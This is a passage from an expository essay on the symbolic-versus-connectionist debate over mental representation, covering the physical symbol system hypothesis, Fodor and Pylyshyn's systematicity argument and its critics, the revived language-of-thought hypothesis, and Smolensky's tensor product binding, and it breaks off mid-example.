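# Whether Knowledge Must Be Symbolic: Symbols and Distributed Representations in Minds and Neural Networks

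## What is in dispute when people ask whether knowledge must be symbolic

Cognitive scientists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued for decades about how minds and machines represent what they know. On the older view, thinking is combining and rearranging symbols by rule, where symbols are discrete items like words or the terms of a formula. Connectionists hold that thinking can arise in networks of simple units, which learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. Large language models now bear on the argument because they are neural networks that do well at language, mathematics and programming, which theorists had usually explained in terms of symbols.

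A linguist would store the sentence "cats chase dogs" as a labelled tree, in which a sentence node branches into a subject (cats) and a predicate, and the predicate branches into a verb (chase) and an object (dogs). A neural network stores the same sentence as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers that might begin 0.15, 0.30, −0.02. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) shows a pair of this kind side by side. In the tree, you can point to the part that stands for the cats and see that it is the subject, but no part of the list obviously stands for the cats. The tree and the list therefore look like rival accounts of what it is to know that cats chase dogs. On the first account, it is having the right parts in the right arrangement, and on the second, it is being in some overall state that leads to the right behaviour.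 Much of the dispute is about whether these accounts really are rivals.

### Symbol systems

A symbol system builds complex representations out of discrete, reusable parts and transforms them by rules that depend on how the parts are arranged. Newell and Simon gave the classic definition in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture. Their symbols are physical patterns that can be combined into larger expressions, for instance by being placed next to one another. The system also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions.

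Two more notions, designation and interpretation, connect expressions to the world and to action. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. Newell and Simon added completeness conditions, including that a symbol may designate any expression and that the number of expressions has essentially no upper bound. As they intended, a general-purpose computer comes close to meeting all these conditions.

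Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence, by which they meant roughly the scope of intelligence that people show. "Necessary" means that any system showing general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means only that someone could organise any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence, so a payroll database that doesn't show it is not a counterexample. They offered the hypothesis as an empirical one that could be false, and likened it to the cell doctrine and the germ theory of disease. The comparison with germ theory is odd, because they noted that germ theory has many exceptions, while a claim about "any" intelligent system allows none.

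Newell and Simon's hypothesis is about the architecture of the intelligent system itself. They knew that a universal computer can run any computation that someone can specify, and they said that their hypothesis went well beyond that fact. So the hypothesis is not true of language models merely because they run on digital computers, which are symbol systems. For a neural network, the question concerns the states that carry information about cats and dogs, not the machine code that multiplies the numbers.

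The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes a related claim, that thinkers think in a mental language, often called Mentalese, whose words combine into sentences. On this view, to believe that whales are mammals is to stand in the right psychological relation to a Mentalese sentence containing a word for whales and a word for mammals. Such a language is compositional: the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine.

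### Units, weights and language models

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, describes the other kind of machine, a network of units that each have a numerical activation. Units influence one another through connections, each with a strength, or weight. One unit's influence on another is its activation times the weight of the connection between them, so a unit with an activation of 0.5 acting through a weight of −2 contributes −1. The receiving unit computes its own activation from such contributions using a simple formula. The activations of a group of units at one moment form an activity vector.

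Learning changes the weights. In many networks, a training procedure does this using examples of inputs and correct outputs, and no one decides what the units in the middle should stand for. Smolensky compares the weights to the program in a conventional computer. "What the network knows" can therefore refer either to the temporary activity vector while the network processes a particular sentence or to the weights, which remain afterward. A document stays in a filing cabinet when nobody is reading it, but Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) write in *Distributed Representations* that a network's inactive patterns do not exist anywhere; the connections can only re-create them.

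A language model is a very large network of this sort. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The vectors then pass through many layers. In a transformer, the design behind current models, the vector at one position can take in information from another position through a process called attention, so the vector at "dogs" comes to reflect the "cats" and "chase" before it. At the end, the model converts the last vector into a probability for every token that could come next. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes how training consists largely of adjusting the weights, over trillions of tokens, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model's input and output are both discrete tokens, and the dispute is about the processing in between.

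### Two distinctions that people run together

The opposite of "distributed" is "local", though people often treat it as "symbolic". In a local representation one unit stands for one concept, while in a distributed representation each item is a pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many items. Connectionists have used both. Marcus (2003), in *Multilayer Perceptrons*, lists network models in which a single node stands for a word, a letter in a sequence, or a location in an artificial retina.

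Whether a representation is structured is a separate question from whether it is distributed. A structured representation allows a later process to recover both the parts and the role each part plays. An invented example shows that a representation can be distributed without being structured. Suppose a network has two units for words and represents "cats" as (1, 2), "chase" as (3, 1) and "dogs" as (2, 4). The code is distributed because each word is a pattern over both units. If the network stores a sentence by adding up the patterns for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both become (6, 7), so a later process can't tell who chases whom. McCoy and colleagues point out that the same loss would make 4 − 7 indistinguishable from 7 − 4 in arithmetic, and "if P then Q" indistinguishable from "if Q then P" in logic.

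If the network has six units, two for each role, and the word patterns stay the same, "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 4) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (2, 4, 3, 1, 1, 2). Every word is still a pattern and no unit stands for any one word, but a process that reads the first two numbers can always tell who is doing the chasing. Linking an item to its role is called binding. The role is the position, such as subject, and the item in it, such as cats, is called the filler.

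| | No record of roles | Parts and roles recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | One unit each for cats, chase and dogs, all switched on together | A node for the sentence, with labelled links to one node each for cats, chase and dogs |
| **Distributed** | The sum of the three word patterns, (6, 7) in either order | The cats pattern in a group of units for the agent, the dogs pattern in a group for the patient |

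People forget the bottom right cell. Hinton and colleagues, founders of the connectionist movement, described a scheme that belongs there, in which the fact that chimpanzees like onions puts a chimpanzee pattern in an "agent" module and an onion pattern in a "patient" module. They also warned readers against treating distributed representations as an alternative to the symbolic schemes of the time. They thought it more useful to see them as one way of building those schemes in parallel hardware, with some useful additional properties. One of these is automatic generalisation. If gorillas have a pattern similar to that of chimpanzees, then teaching the network that chimpanzees like onions also changes what it will infer about gorillas. *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, similarly argues that overlap between the codes for different concepts does not reliably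 separate connectionist representations from classical ones.

So a long list of numbers is evidence neither for nor against symbolic structure. The six-number code above is easy to read because each role has its own block. Stretching and rotating the space could make every number mix all three words. A person looking at the numbers would then see no structure, but a network could still undo the mixing. Smolensky's tensor product representations provide a general mathematical method for constructing codes of this kind.

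Recoverable roles are not quite enough for a symbol system. A network could have one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated vector for "cats as object". Adding such vectors would distinguish the two sentences, but the network would have to learn every pairing of word and position separately, and nothing in its states would show that both vectors represent cats. By definition, a symbol system has reusable parts, and this network has none smaller than the pairing of a word with a position.

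### Levels of description and three positions

Much confusion comes from asking whether a system "is" symbolic without saying at which level of description. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels, which can be illustrated with a cash register. At the computational level, we describe what the register computes and why. It adds, because addition is the operation that fits our rules for combining prices. At the algorithmic level, we describe how it adds, for example by using decimal numerals and a procedure for carrying digits. At the implementation level, we describe the wheels or transistors. Many different algorithms can produce the same sum, and each can run on many different devices.

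Griffiths and colleagues use these levels to warn that people may behave as logic prescribes without having rules of inference in their heads. Logic may describe only the problem they are solving, at the computational level, while the process that solves it approximates logic by other means. Most of the dispute about symbols concerns the algorithmic level, and there are three main positions.

Implementationalism is the view that a network can think systematically only by carrying out the operations of a symbol system. On this view, symbols and rules make up the algorithm, and units and weights belong to the level below, as transistors do in a computer. Smolensky insisted on a strict reading of "implement". When a computer runs a Lisp program, its states, described in Lisp's vocabulary, change exactly as the program specifies. An implementationalist expects a network's states, described as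 symbols, to follow the rules just as exactly.

Eliminativists think a theory of cognition can drop symbols or keep them only as a rough description. McCoy and colleagues quote this camp's description of symbolic theories as "occasionally useful but often misleading". Someone can hold this view about the algorithm and still accept that a grammar is a good computational-level account of what speakers get right. Griffiths and colleagues come close to holding both views. They think symbolic systems characterise the problems that minds solve, and that networks increasingly explain how minds solve them, but they leave open that the networks may themselves implement symbols.

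Limitivism, a term Smolensky coined, is the view that networks approximate symbol systems and would match them exactly only in an idealised limit. He modelled it on the relation between Newtonian and quantum mechanics. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false if quantum mechanics is true, but quantum mechanics explains why Newton's laws are so nearly correct for large, slow bodies. For networks, the limit might be one in which the number of units goes to infinity, learning continues forever, or the overlap between stored vectors shrinks to zero. McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism for today's language models without committing to a particular limit.

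Limitivism differs from eliminativism in requiring an explanation of why symbolic theories work as well as they do. An eliminativist can admit that a symbolic theory often gives the right answer. Smolensky also requires that the theory's near-truth follow from the laws of the network, within a stated range of circumstances and to a stated degree. This requirement matters for testing, because if limitivists state neither the range nor the degree, almost any symbolic theory that works most of the time will count as a success for them.

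The philosopher Robert Van Gulick, in a commentary printed with Smolensky's article, questioned whether exactness was the right thing to argue about. He doubted that any level of the mind has an exact and complete formal description, and thought it better to ask which level yields generalisations that help us understand cognition. Smolensky answered that exactness determines whether researchers should build network versions of Lisp's basic operations or something new that does the same jobs in a way suited to networks. That answer is less persuasive now that training, rather than a designer, settles most of what happens inside a model. Exactness still matters, though, because a model that only approximates a rule will break it in some cases, and we would like to know which.

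### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

The ability to think that John loves Mary comes with the ability to think that Mary loves John. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn centred their 1988 case for symbols on this property, called systematicity. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) observe in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that the 1988 claim was about representations, whereas most later tests of networks measure behaviour.

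A system behaves systematically if, when it can deal with "cats chase dogs", it can also deal with "dogs chase cats". It has systematic representations if its states for the two sentences use the same pieces in different roles. A system can behave systematically without having systematic representations. For example, ten animals and the verb "chase" give ninety sentences with two different animals in them. A table with ninety unrelated entries could give the correct answer to "who is chasing?" every time, so its behaviour over those sentences would be systematic. But it would have no entries for sentences about an eleventh animal.

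Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested a language model. In one task, an animal sees a pair of matching shapes and has to choose which of two other pairs also contains matching shapes. Researchers took success as a sign that the animal could reason about sameness. Later work showed that some animals solved the task by responding to how much the items varied, without grasping the relation. Failure can also mislead, because a young child who does not search for a hidden toy may lack the idea that objects persist, or may be distracted or bored.

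Vegner and colleagues consider what different test results imply about a network's representations. If a network can pass a test without recombining anything, neither passing nor failing shows whether its representations are systematic. If the test does require recombination and the network passes, anyone who accepts Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasoning will infer that its representations are systematic, but proving this would require examining the network's internals. If the network fails, it may lack systematic representations, or it may have them in one component while a component nearer the output causes the error.

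How much recombination a test requires depends on the network's training data. Robert Hadley proposed a scale for this in 1994. A system has weak systematicity if it can handle new combinations of words, each in a position where that word appeared in training. It has strong systematicity if it can also handle words in positions where they never appeared in training, and can do so inside embedded clauses as well. Handling "dogs chase cats" is much harder for a network trained on "cats" only as a subject than for one trained on both words in both positions. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, it is seldom easy to tell which case applies.

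### What the evidence has to settle

"Must knowledge be symbolic?" bundles together several questions, and an answer to one of them can leave the others untouched.

What format a network's states have is a question of fact about particular systems. Researchers can investigate it by trying to recover parts and roles from activity vectors, and by causal intervention, which means changing a state on purpose and checking whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. The answer may well differ between a small network that reverses lists and a language model, or between two tasks in the same model. Even good measurements would leave a philosophical problem about when one system counts as implementing another, which Griffiths and colleagues list among the problems still to be worked out.

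Finding symbolic structure, even in many successful networks, does not show that a symbolic format is necessary for success. A single clear counterexample would be more informative. If a system passed a well-designed test of systematic behaviour, and analysis showed that it had no systematic representations, then Fodor and Pylyshyn would be wrong. Newell and Simon would also be wrong if the system were generally intelligent.

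Another question is whether having a symbolic format is enough for knowledge or reasoning. A tree diagram of "cats chase dogs" has the required structure, but putting one in a drawer doesn't give the drawer knowledge of cats. Newell and Simon's definition requires more than structure, since an expression designates cats only if the system can affect cats or behave in ways that depend on them. Mapping a network's vectors can't by itself settle whether this is the right additional requirement, or whether a system that deals only in text can meet it.

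## The argument that thought needs symbols, and the replies to it

Later defenders and critics of symbols mostly start from Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Both sides accept that minds have states that represent the world and that the brain is a network of neurons. They disagree about how the representational states relate to one another. In connectionism as Fodor and Pylyshyn describe it, the only relation between these states is that one can excite or inhibit another. In the theories they defend, which they call Classical, one representation can also be part of another.

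### Inferring A from "A and B"

They compare two simple machines. One has a tape on which it writes expressions such as "A&B", "C&D" and "A&C&D". Whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the tape, the machine writes P. The other machine is a network with a node labelled "A&B", a node labelled "A", and a connection through which the "A&B" node excites the "A" node. Both machines get from "A&B" to "A".

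The tape machine gets from "A&B" to "A" because the first string literally contains the second. Its operation applies to any string of the same form, however long the parts are. Given "(A or B or C) & (D or E or F)", it writes "(A or B or C)", even if its designer never thought of that expression. The operation is structure-sensitive, meaning that it picks out representations by the arrangement of their parts, and that arrangement determines the result.

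In the network, the label "A&B" has parts, but the node it names does not. The labels don't affect how the network runs, so renaming the nodes would not change how activity flows. The connection that lets the network infer A from "A&B" also doesn't let it infer C from "C&D". That inference requires another pair of nodes and another connection, and if the network learns, that connection will typically depend on how often the two nodes were active together in training.

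The tape machine does not need a written rule, because engineers can wire the rule in. The expression on the tape does have to be explicit. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that Classical theorists had argued for decades about which rules, if any, minds represent explicitly, so showing that a network stores no list of rules does not refute the Classical theory. The theory does require that the parts of a symbolic expression correspond to physical parts of the system's state, and that those parts and their arrangement cause what the system does next.

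### The argument and the dilemma

The argument has five steps:

1. Thought is productive, systematic, compositional and inferentially coherent.
2. Representations with constituent structure, together with structure-sensitive operations, explain these facts.
3. Networks in which only causal connections relate the representational states do not explain them.
4. We should prefer the theory of mental architecture that explains them.
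5. So the architecture of the mind, at the level of representations, is not connectionist.

Productivity means that there is no fixed limit on the number of different thoughts a person could in principle have. It is the easiest of the four to deny, because each person only ever has finitely many. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed out that people can barely follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this difficulty to limited memory and attention, since people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. They added that other nested sentences are easy, such as the one in the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. But they were willing to leave the matter open and base their argument on systematicity, which does not require infinite capacities.

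Their evidence for systematicity is that you don't find native speakers who can say that John loves the girl but can't say that the girl loves John. Someone learning from a phrase book, where each page can be learned separately, could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Vocabulary can be learned piecemeal in this way, since knowing the word "cat" doesn't help with "deciduous conifer", but grammar can't. If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, then thought is systematic too.

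Compositionality is the further principle that a word contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it appears. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid only if "slower than" refers to the same relation each time. Some connectionists had suggested that a symbol's meaning might vary with context, with only a family resemblance between the variants. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that nobody had defined a kind of resemblance that would keep such inferences valid.

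Inferential coherence is systematicity applied to reasoning. People who infer P from "P and Q and R" also infer P from "P and Q". A network can have the connection for one of these inferences without having the connection for the other. It could equally simplify conjunctions with three or five parts but not those with two or four.

Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, illustrates the explanation in step 2 with a mind that has only four possible thoughts: that John loves John, that John loves Mary, that Mary loves John and that Mary loves Mary. If the mind builds its thoughts out of concepts, then losing the concept of Mary removes both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". If it instead has four unrelated symbols, with a heart meaning that John loves Mary and a club meaning that Mary loves John, there is no reason to expect that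 losing the heart would affect the club. The constituent theory also explains why the thoughts that come and go together are about the same people and the same relation, and much of its appeal is that it does so with no further assumption.

For step 3, Fodor and Pylyshyn had to answer an existing suggestion that the network could have separate units for "John as subject" and "Mary as object". Such units are enough for a single sentence, but they can't distinguish some combinations of beliefs. If someone believes that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the active units are John-subject, Bill-subject, Mary-object, Sally-object, loves and hates. The same units would be active for the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Adding finer units, such as one for being the person who loves Mary, separates the two beliefs, but the number of units then approaches the number of sentences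 in the language. The remaining option is to give the units an internal grammar, which is what the Classical theory proposes.

This creates a dilemma for connectionists. A network whose representations have no constituents fails to explain systematicity, while one whose representations have constituents, and whose processes respond to them, merely implements a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to the second outcome. They compared it to the relation between molecules and geology, where a model of the molecules in a rock is not a new theory of mountains. But it was a problem for the many connectionists who had been offering a new theory of the mind.

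A connectionist could take a middle position by accepting structured representations but holding that thought moves from one to the next only by association. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this pointless, because the structure would then play no part in reasoning. A connectionist could instead make the more modest claim that networks explain only some mental processes, such as drawing statistical inferences, and they found this plausible.

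The force of the dilemma depends on what "implement" means. On Smolensky's strict reading, a network implements a symbol system only if it reproduces that system exactly at a lower level. The limitivist holds that a network can then escape the dilemma if its states have recoverable parts and roles but it follows the rules only approximately. Such a network has structure for explaining systematicity without implementing a symbol system in the strict sense.

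### Does the argument prove too much?

Two years later, in *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong*, the philosopher David Chalmers offered what he called the simplest refutation. Fodor and Pylyshyn start with a small network in which each node stands for one proposition, show that this network lacks constituents, and then claim that nothing changes if each node is really a pattern over many units. Chalmers replies that if this were right, no network could have compositional representations. But everyone agrees that some do, because engineers can build a network that implements a Turing machine, and a Turing machine can run a symbol system. Chalmers finds no step in the argument that exempts such networks, so something in it must be wrong.

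He compares Fodor and Pylyshyn to a scientist who proves from first principles that life cannot arise on any planet. When someone mentions the Earth, she replies that she meant any planet except the Earth. But her proof contains no exception for the Earth, and any revision that adds one may also allow life on other planets.

Chalmers argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn go wrong in moving from single nodes to distributed patterns. They wrote that spreading a representation over many units "in no way implies" that it has constituents. He agrees, but says they needed the much stronger claim that such a representation cannot have constituents. He accuses them of a lack of imagination about how a pattern can carry meaning. By then Smolensky had devised a way to store structured items in vectors, and Chalmers himself had trained a network to turn active sentences into passive ones without first unpacking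 them into words.

The charge is partly unfair. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a network can have combinatorial representations if someone uses it to implement a Turing machine. They deny only that a system can have them while being connectionist at the level where its states represent things. In an implementation, the states that represent things stand in part-whole relations, so step 3 does not apply. Read this way, the argument is consistent but much narrower. It rules out only networks whose representations have no constituents, and someone still has to show, for each network, that it is one of these. Chalmers is right that a toy example with two or three nodes can't show this.

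Antony (1991), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, objects to the same point for a different reason, arguing that the claim that Classical and connectionist theories are incompatible begs the question. That seems right if "connectionist" means "having no constituents", because the incompatibility then follows from the definition and we learn nothing about what networks can do.

Chalmers also asks what would follow if every network that handled compositional thought did implement a symbol system. He imagines two behaviourists, Fido and Pavlovian, addressing the first cognitive psychologists. They argue that since conditioning is a fact, a cognitive theory either ignores it and is defective, or accounts for it and merely implements behaviourism. Their mistake is to treat conditioning as the whole of the mind. Chalmers makes the same point about compositionality, which he says matters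 much less for perception, motor control, memory and judgments of similarity. This is a good defence of connectionism as a research programme, but it gives less support to the claim that structured thought can do without symbols, because it grants for the sake of argument that such thought needs them.

### How good an explanation is it?

Steps 2 to 4 are an inference to the best explanation, in which we compare the available accounts of an observation and accept the one that explains it best. Antony calls the argument an invalid instance of this form, though he thinks it leaves connectionists with a serious empirical challenge. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves say that no other explanations seem to be available, and that Classical architecture is the only mechanism known to produce pervasive systematicity. This weakens their argument, because the only available explanation may still be unlikely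 to be true, particularly when the rival research programme is only a few years old.

Other critics reject the premise that thought is systematic, and Aizawa reports that some have called systematicity a myth or a hoax. The paper reports no experiments on it and relies on what any speaker of English will notice. Read strictly, the claim is that anyone who can think that *a* stands in relation *R* to *b* can also think that *b* stands in *R* to *a*, for any items and any relation. Several philosophers have offered counterexamples to this, including Johnson (2004) in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*. One possible counterexample is the thought that Mary solved the equation, because it's unclear what someone would be thinking who thought that the equation solved Mary.

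Fodor and Pylyshyn admitted that nobody knows exactly how systematic natural languages are. Fodor had already written in 1987 that even a little systematicity was enough for his purposes, because rival theories were compatible with thought having none. Aizawa therefore restates the challenge as explaining why thought is as systematic as it is. He also draws on Noam Chomsky's linguistics of the 1960s for some of the missing evidence of systematicity. Most sentences that adults hear are new to them, yet adults understand them at once, so experience with one sample of sentences must give them the ability to understand many others.

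This saves the premise but creates a problem. According to the 1988 paper, a competence that included one thought but not another with the same structure would be "at best, an embarrassment for the theory, and at worst a refutation". If human thought is only partly systematic, connectionists have to explain why some of it is systematic, and Classical theorists have to explain why the rest is not.

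The case that animal minds are systematic was even weaker. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that if they were not, some animals could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They called this an empirical question and said they were prepared to bet that no such animals exist.

### Aizawa's objection

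A more surprising objection is that the Classical theory does not explain systematicity either. Aizawa (1997), in *Explaining Systematicity*, compares the argument from systematicity with explanatory arguments from the history of science. He concludes that connectionism as such does not explain systematicity, and that the argument's standard for an explanation is too high for the Classical theory to meet.

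Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, restate his central example. A Turing machine has symbols that include "John", "Mary", "Jane" and "loves". Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the three reversals. A program could do this by ranking the names and allowing a sentence only if the lover ranks above the beloved. The machine's representations are fully compositional, because it builds its sentences from reusable parts and their meanings depend on those parts and how they combine. Yet it can represent John's loving Mary but not Mary's loving John.

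Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted the kind of explanation that Copernicus gave for why Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could account for this by supposing that the large circles carrying the two planets turn in step with the Sun, but nothing else in his system required it. In Copernicus's system, the two planets circle the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, so they can never appear opposite it. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a connectionist could decide to build only networks that have a node for "Mary loves John" whenever they have one for "John loves Mary", but they dismissed this as a stipulation with no mechanism behind it. Aizawa replies that a Classical theorist who says the mental grammar lets any name fill either position is also making a stipulation, because grammars that restrict the positions are just as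 Classical.

Adding recursion, so that the grammar can apply its rules to their own output, doesn't help. A recursive grammar guarantees some relations between sentences, since a system that can represent a sentence can also represent its negation, and the negation of that. But it does not guarantee that the system can also represent the sentence with its names swapped. Aizawa shows that for any finite set of sentences, there is a recursive grammar that generates some of them and leaves out others.

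Robert Hadley, who had built a network model of sentence comprehension with Michael Hayward, argues in *Explaining Systematicity: A Reply to Kenneth Aizawa* that the standard is too high, since many accepted scientific explanations could not meet it. He may be right, but a lower standard helps both sides. The Classical theorist may add that children learn or inherit a grammar with one category of noun phrase for both positions, and the connectionist may add facts about how the network learned. Choosing between the two accounts then depends on which addition has better independent support, which a description of the two architectures can't settle.

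Eponon and colleagues use Aizawa's point against present-day AI, arguing that the transformer permits systematic behaviour without requiring it. They compare techniques such as prompting a model to write out its reasoning, or training it on human feedback, to Ptolemy's extra assumption. They conclude that language models fail on novel combinations because of their architecture, and that scaling them up won't fix this. The conclusion doesn't follow, because many instances of an architecture can have a property that the architecture doesn't guarantee. With a slightly different program, the machine with the ranked names will write all six sentences. Likewise, we can infer little about what a particular trained model has learned to do from what the transformer guarantees before training.

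### The revived language of thought

The most ambitious recent defence of a language of thought, *The best game in town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum 2023), mostly leaves systematicity aside. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think the argument from systematicity was a good one, but they note that other formats, such as maps, also build complex representations out of parts, and they want to allow for languages of thought that are not fully systematic. Instead, they list six properties of a language of thought and look for them in vision, in infants and animals, and in fast, automatic thinking, where language should have least influence.

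| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Parts can go missing one at a time. Delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and "pink" remains, whereas in a picture the same patch shows both colour and shape. |
| Role-filler independence | "John" is the same item whether he loves or someone loves him, and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it. |
| Predicate–argument structure | A property applies to an individual to give something true or false, as in "John smokes". |
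| Logical operators | There are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if". |
| Inferential promiscuity | The representations feed automatic inferences without help from natural language. |
| Abstract conceptual content | A symbol can stand for bottles without specifying any shape or colour. |

No single property is essential, and perhaps none is necessary. The prediction is that the properties cluster, so that finding some of them in a mental system makes the others more likely.

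Much of the evidence concerns object files, the visual system's short-lived records of the objects it is tracking. People forget an object's colour and its orientation independently, which is hard to explain if the record is like a picture. They also swap features between objects. When people track several moving items and two come too close together, they may remember a numeral seen on one as belonging to the other. The representation of the numeral evidently stays intact when this happens. Object files seem to hold abstract categories as well. After seeing a picture of an apple on a moving object, people respond faster to the word "apple" on the same object. The benefit does not spread to associated items, such as bread and butter, so association alone can't explain it.

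Infants seem able to use categories to reason by 4 months, although an earlier experiment had suggested otherwise and looked like a problem for the argument that thought needs symbols. In that experiment, a duck and then a ball came out from behind a screen. Infants aged 12 months expected to find two objects there, but 10-month-olds did not. When later experimenters first demonstrated what each object was for, even 4-month-olds looked longer if there was only one object. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also cite bumblebees that learned, by watching a dummy bee, to roll a ball to the centre of a platform for sugar. They take this as a sign that reasoning with abstract content extends even to some insects.

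Evidence that thought uses logical operators comes from concept learning. Steven Piantadosi and colleagues asked people to work out from examples what an invented word such as "wudsy" meant. It might mean "the tallest object that is either blue or green". They compared people's answers with those of computer models. Models that relied on similarity to stored examples fitted the data poorly. Models that built every logical connective from a single basic one fitted better, and models that started with a full set of connectives fitted better still. Adding quantifiers such as "all" and "some" improved the fit further. In a separate study, French adults, French kindergartners and Himba adults without formal schooling tried to spot the odd shape in a group. A model that encoded each shape as a list of geometric properties matched their performance better than the neural networks the researchers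 tested.

All this is much better evidence than an appeal to what any speaker would notice. It defeats accounts based on picture-like formats, bare associations, and particular neural networks of the time, but it does not count against distributed representations as such, since these can be structured too. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept this. They make no claim about what deep networks can do in principle, decline to predict the state of the field even a year ahead, and offer their six properties as a target for a network that implements a language of thought. They do exclude Smolensky's tensor products, a prominent candidate, because they hold that these sacrifice role-filler independence.

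The cluster is also a loose test. As far as they knew, nobody had looked for logical operators in object files, so their best-studied case lacked evidence on one of the six properties. If no property is strictly necessary, it is hard to say how many could be absent before the hypothesis failed.

In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* (2023), the psychologist Gary Lupyan argues that the hypothesis's predictions about discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators match actual human thinking badly. In his view, the hypothesis describes how human thought ought to work. If he is right, the objection also applies to the 1988 argument, because people would lack some of the regularities that symbols were supposed to explain. Experiments are needed to determine how often people break the rules.

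Joshua Hartshorne and his colleagues are more sympathetic in another commentary on the article. They agree that language-like representations are part of the best account of the mind, but argue that these can't be understood apart from the other parts. The two groups differ mainly in emphasis, since Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also allow for images, associations and architectures like those of deep networks alongside the language of thought. Their reply to the commentaries is modestly titled *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science*, and the original article already said explicitly that their hypothesis was not the only option. They now defend the claim that much biological thought is symbolic, which doesn't depend on showing that thought must be symbolic.

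### Reasoning about systems that nobody has built

Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote about human and animal minds and about the networks that connectionists had proposed by 1988. Readers have since applied their argument to later machines, but only part of it applies to them.

The conditional part of the argument holds for a language model as much as for a network with three nodes, and no experiment could overturn it. If a system's representations have no constituents, then nothing about the representations themselves explains why it can handle "Mary loves John" whenever it can handle "John loves Mary". Any systematicity must come from somewhere else, such as the choice of training examples or a designer's decision about which nodes to include.

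Whether a given network's representations lack constituents is an empirical question that is hard to settle by argument alone. Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that connectionists had not used their mathematics to map the limits of what networks can do, so that one had "very little idea" what various networks were good for. The complaint was fair, but it also meant that their own pessimism could not rest on known limits. They treated learning in networks as basically statistical modelling and doubted that much of cognition consists of analysing statistical relations. Even if they were right about people, we could not deduce from the learning rule alone what internal structure a network might develop to predict its data well.

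An explanation of human systematicity also does not set a requirement for machines. Even if people are systematic because they think in symbols, a machine could match them over some range of sentences by other means, as the table of ninety unrelated entries did for sentences about animals. The table becomes hopeless as the range grows, which is a good reason to take the Classical theory seriously for systems that cope with a very wide range of new sentences. But calling the table hopeless is a judgment about its size, the resources it needs and how it could be learned, and it should be supported with figures.

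The two machines that infer A from "A and B" at least suggest two things to check in a trained network. The first is whether its state when it represents "A and B" contains the same representation of A that it uses on other occasions. The second is whether replacing that representation with the one for C makes the network infer C.

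## How a list of numbers can hold a structured sentence

If a network stores a sentence by adding up its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector. To distinguish them, the network has to record which position each item fills, as well as which items are present. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, and McCoy and colleagues note that the network they usually have in mind is the brain.

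Many connectionists of the 1980s dealt with the problem by giving each position its own group of units. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, took in seven letters at a time through seven separate groups. Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* pointed out two drawbacks. The number of positions has a fixed upper limit, so a network with seven groups has no place for an eighth letter. The code also can't represent similarity between positions, so what the network learns about a word in one position doesn't carry over to a similar position.

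### Multiplying words by roles

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes a more general method, which Smolensky had begun developing in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. In a tensor product representation, both roles and words are patterns of activity. To build one, you describe the structure as a set of pairs, each with a filler and its role. For each pair, you multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector to get a grid of products. Then you add the grids together.

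Suppose "cats" is (1, 0), "dogs" is (0, 1), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out.

| Step | "Cats chase dogs" | "Dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Bind the subject | cats with subject: rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) | dogs with subject: rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) |
| Bind the object | dogs with object: rows (0, 0) and (1, −1) | cats with object: rows (1, −1) and (0, 0) |
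| Add the two grids | rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) | rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) |
| Multiply by the subject vector | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
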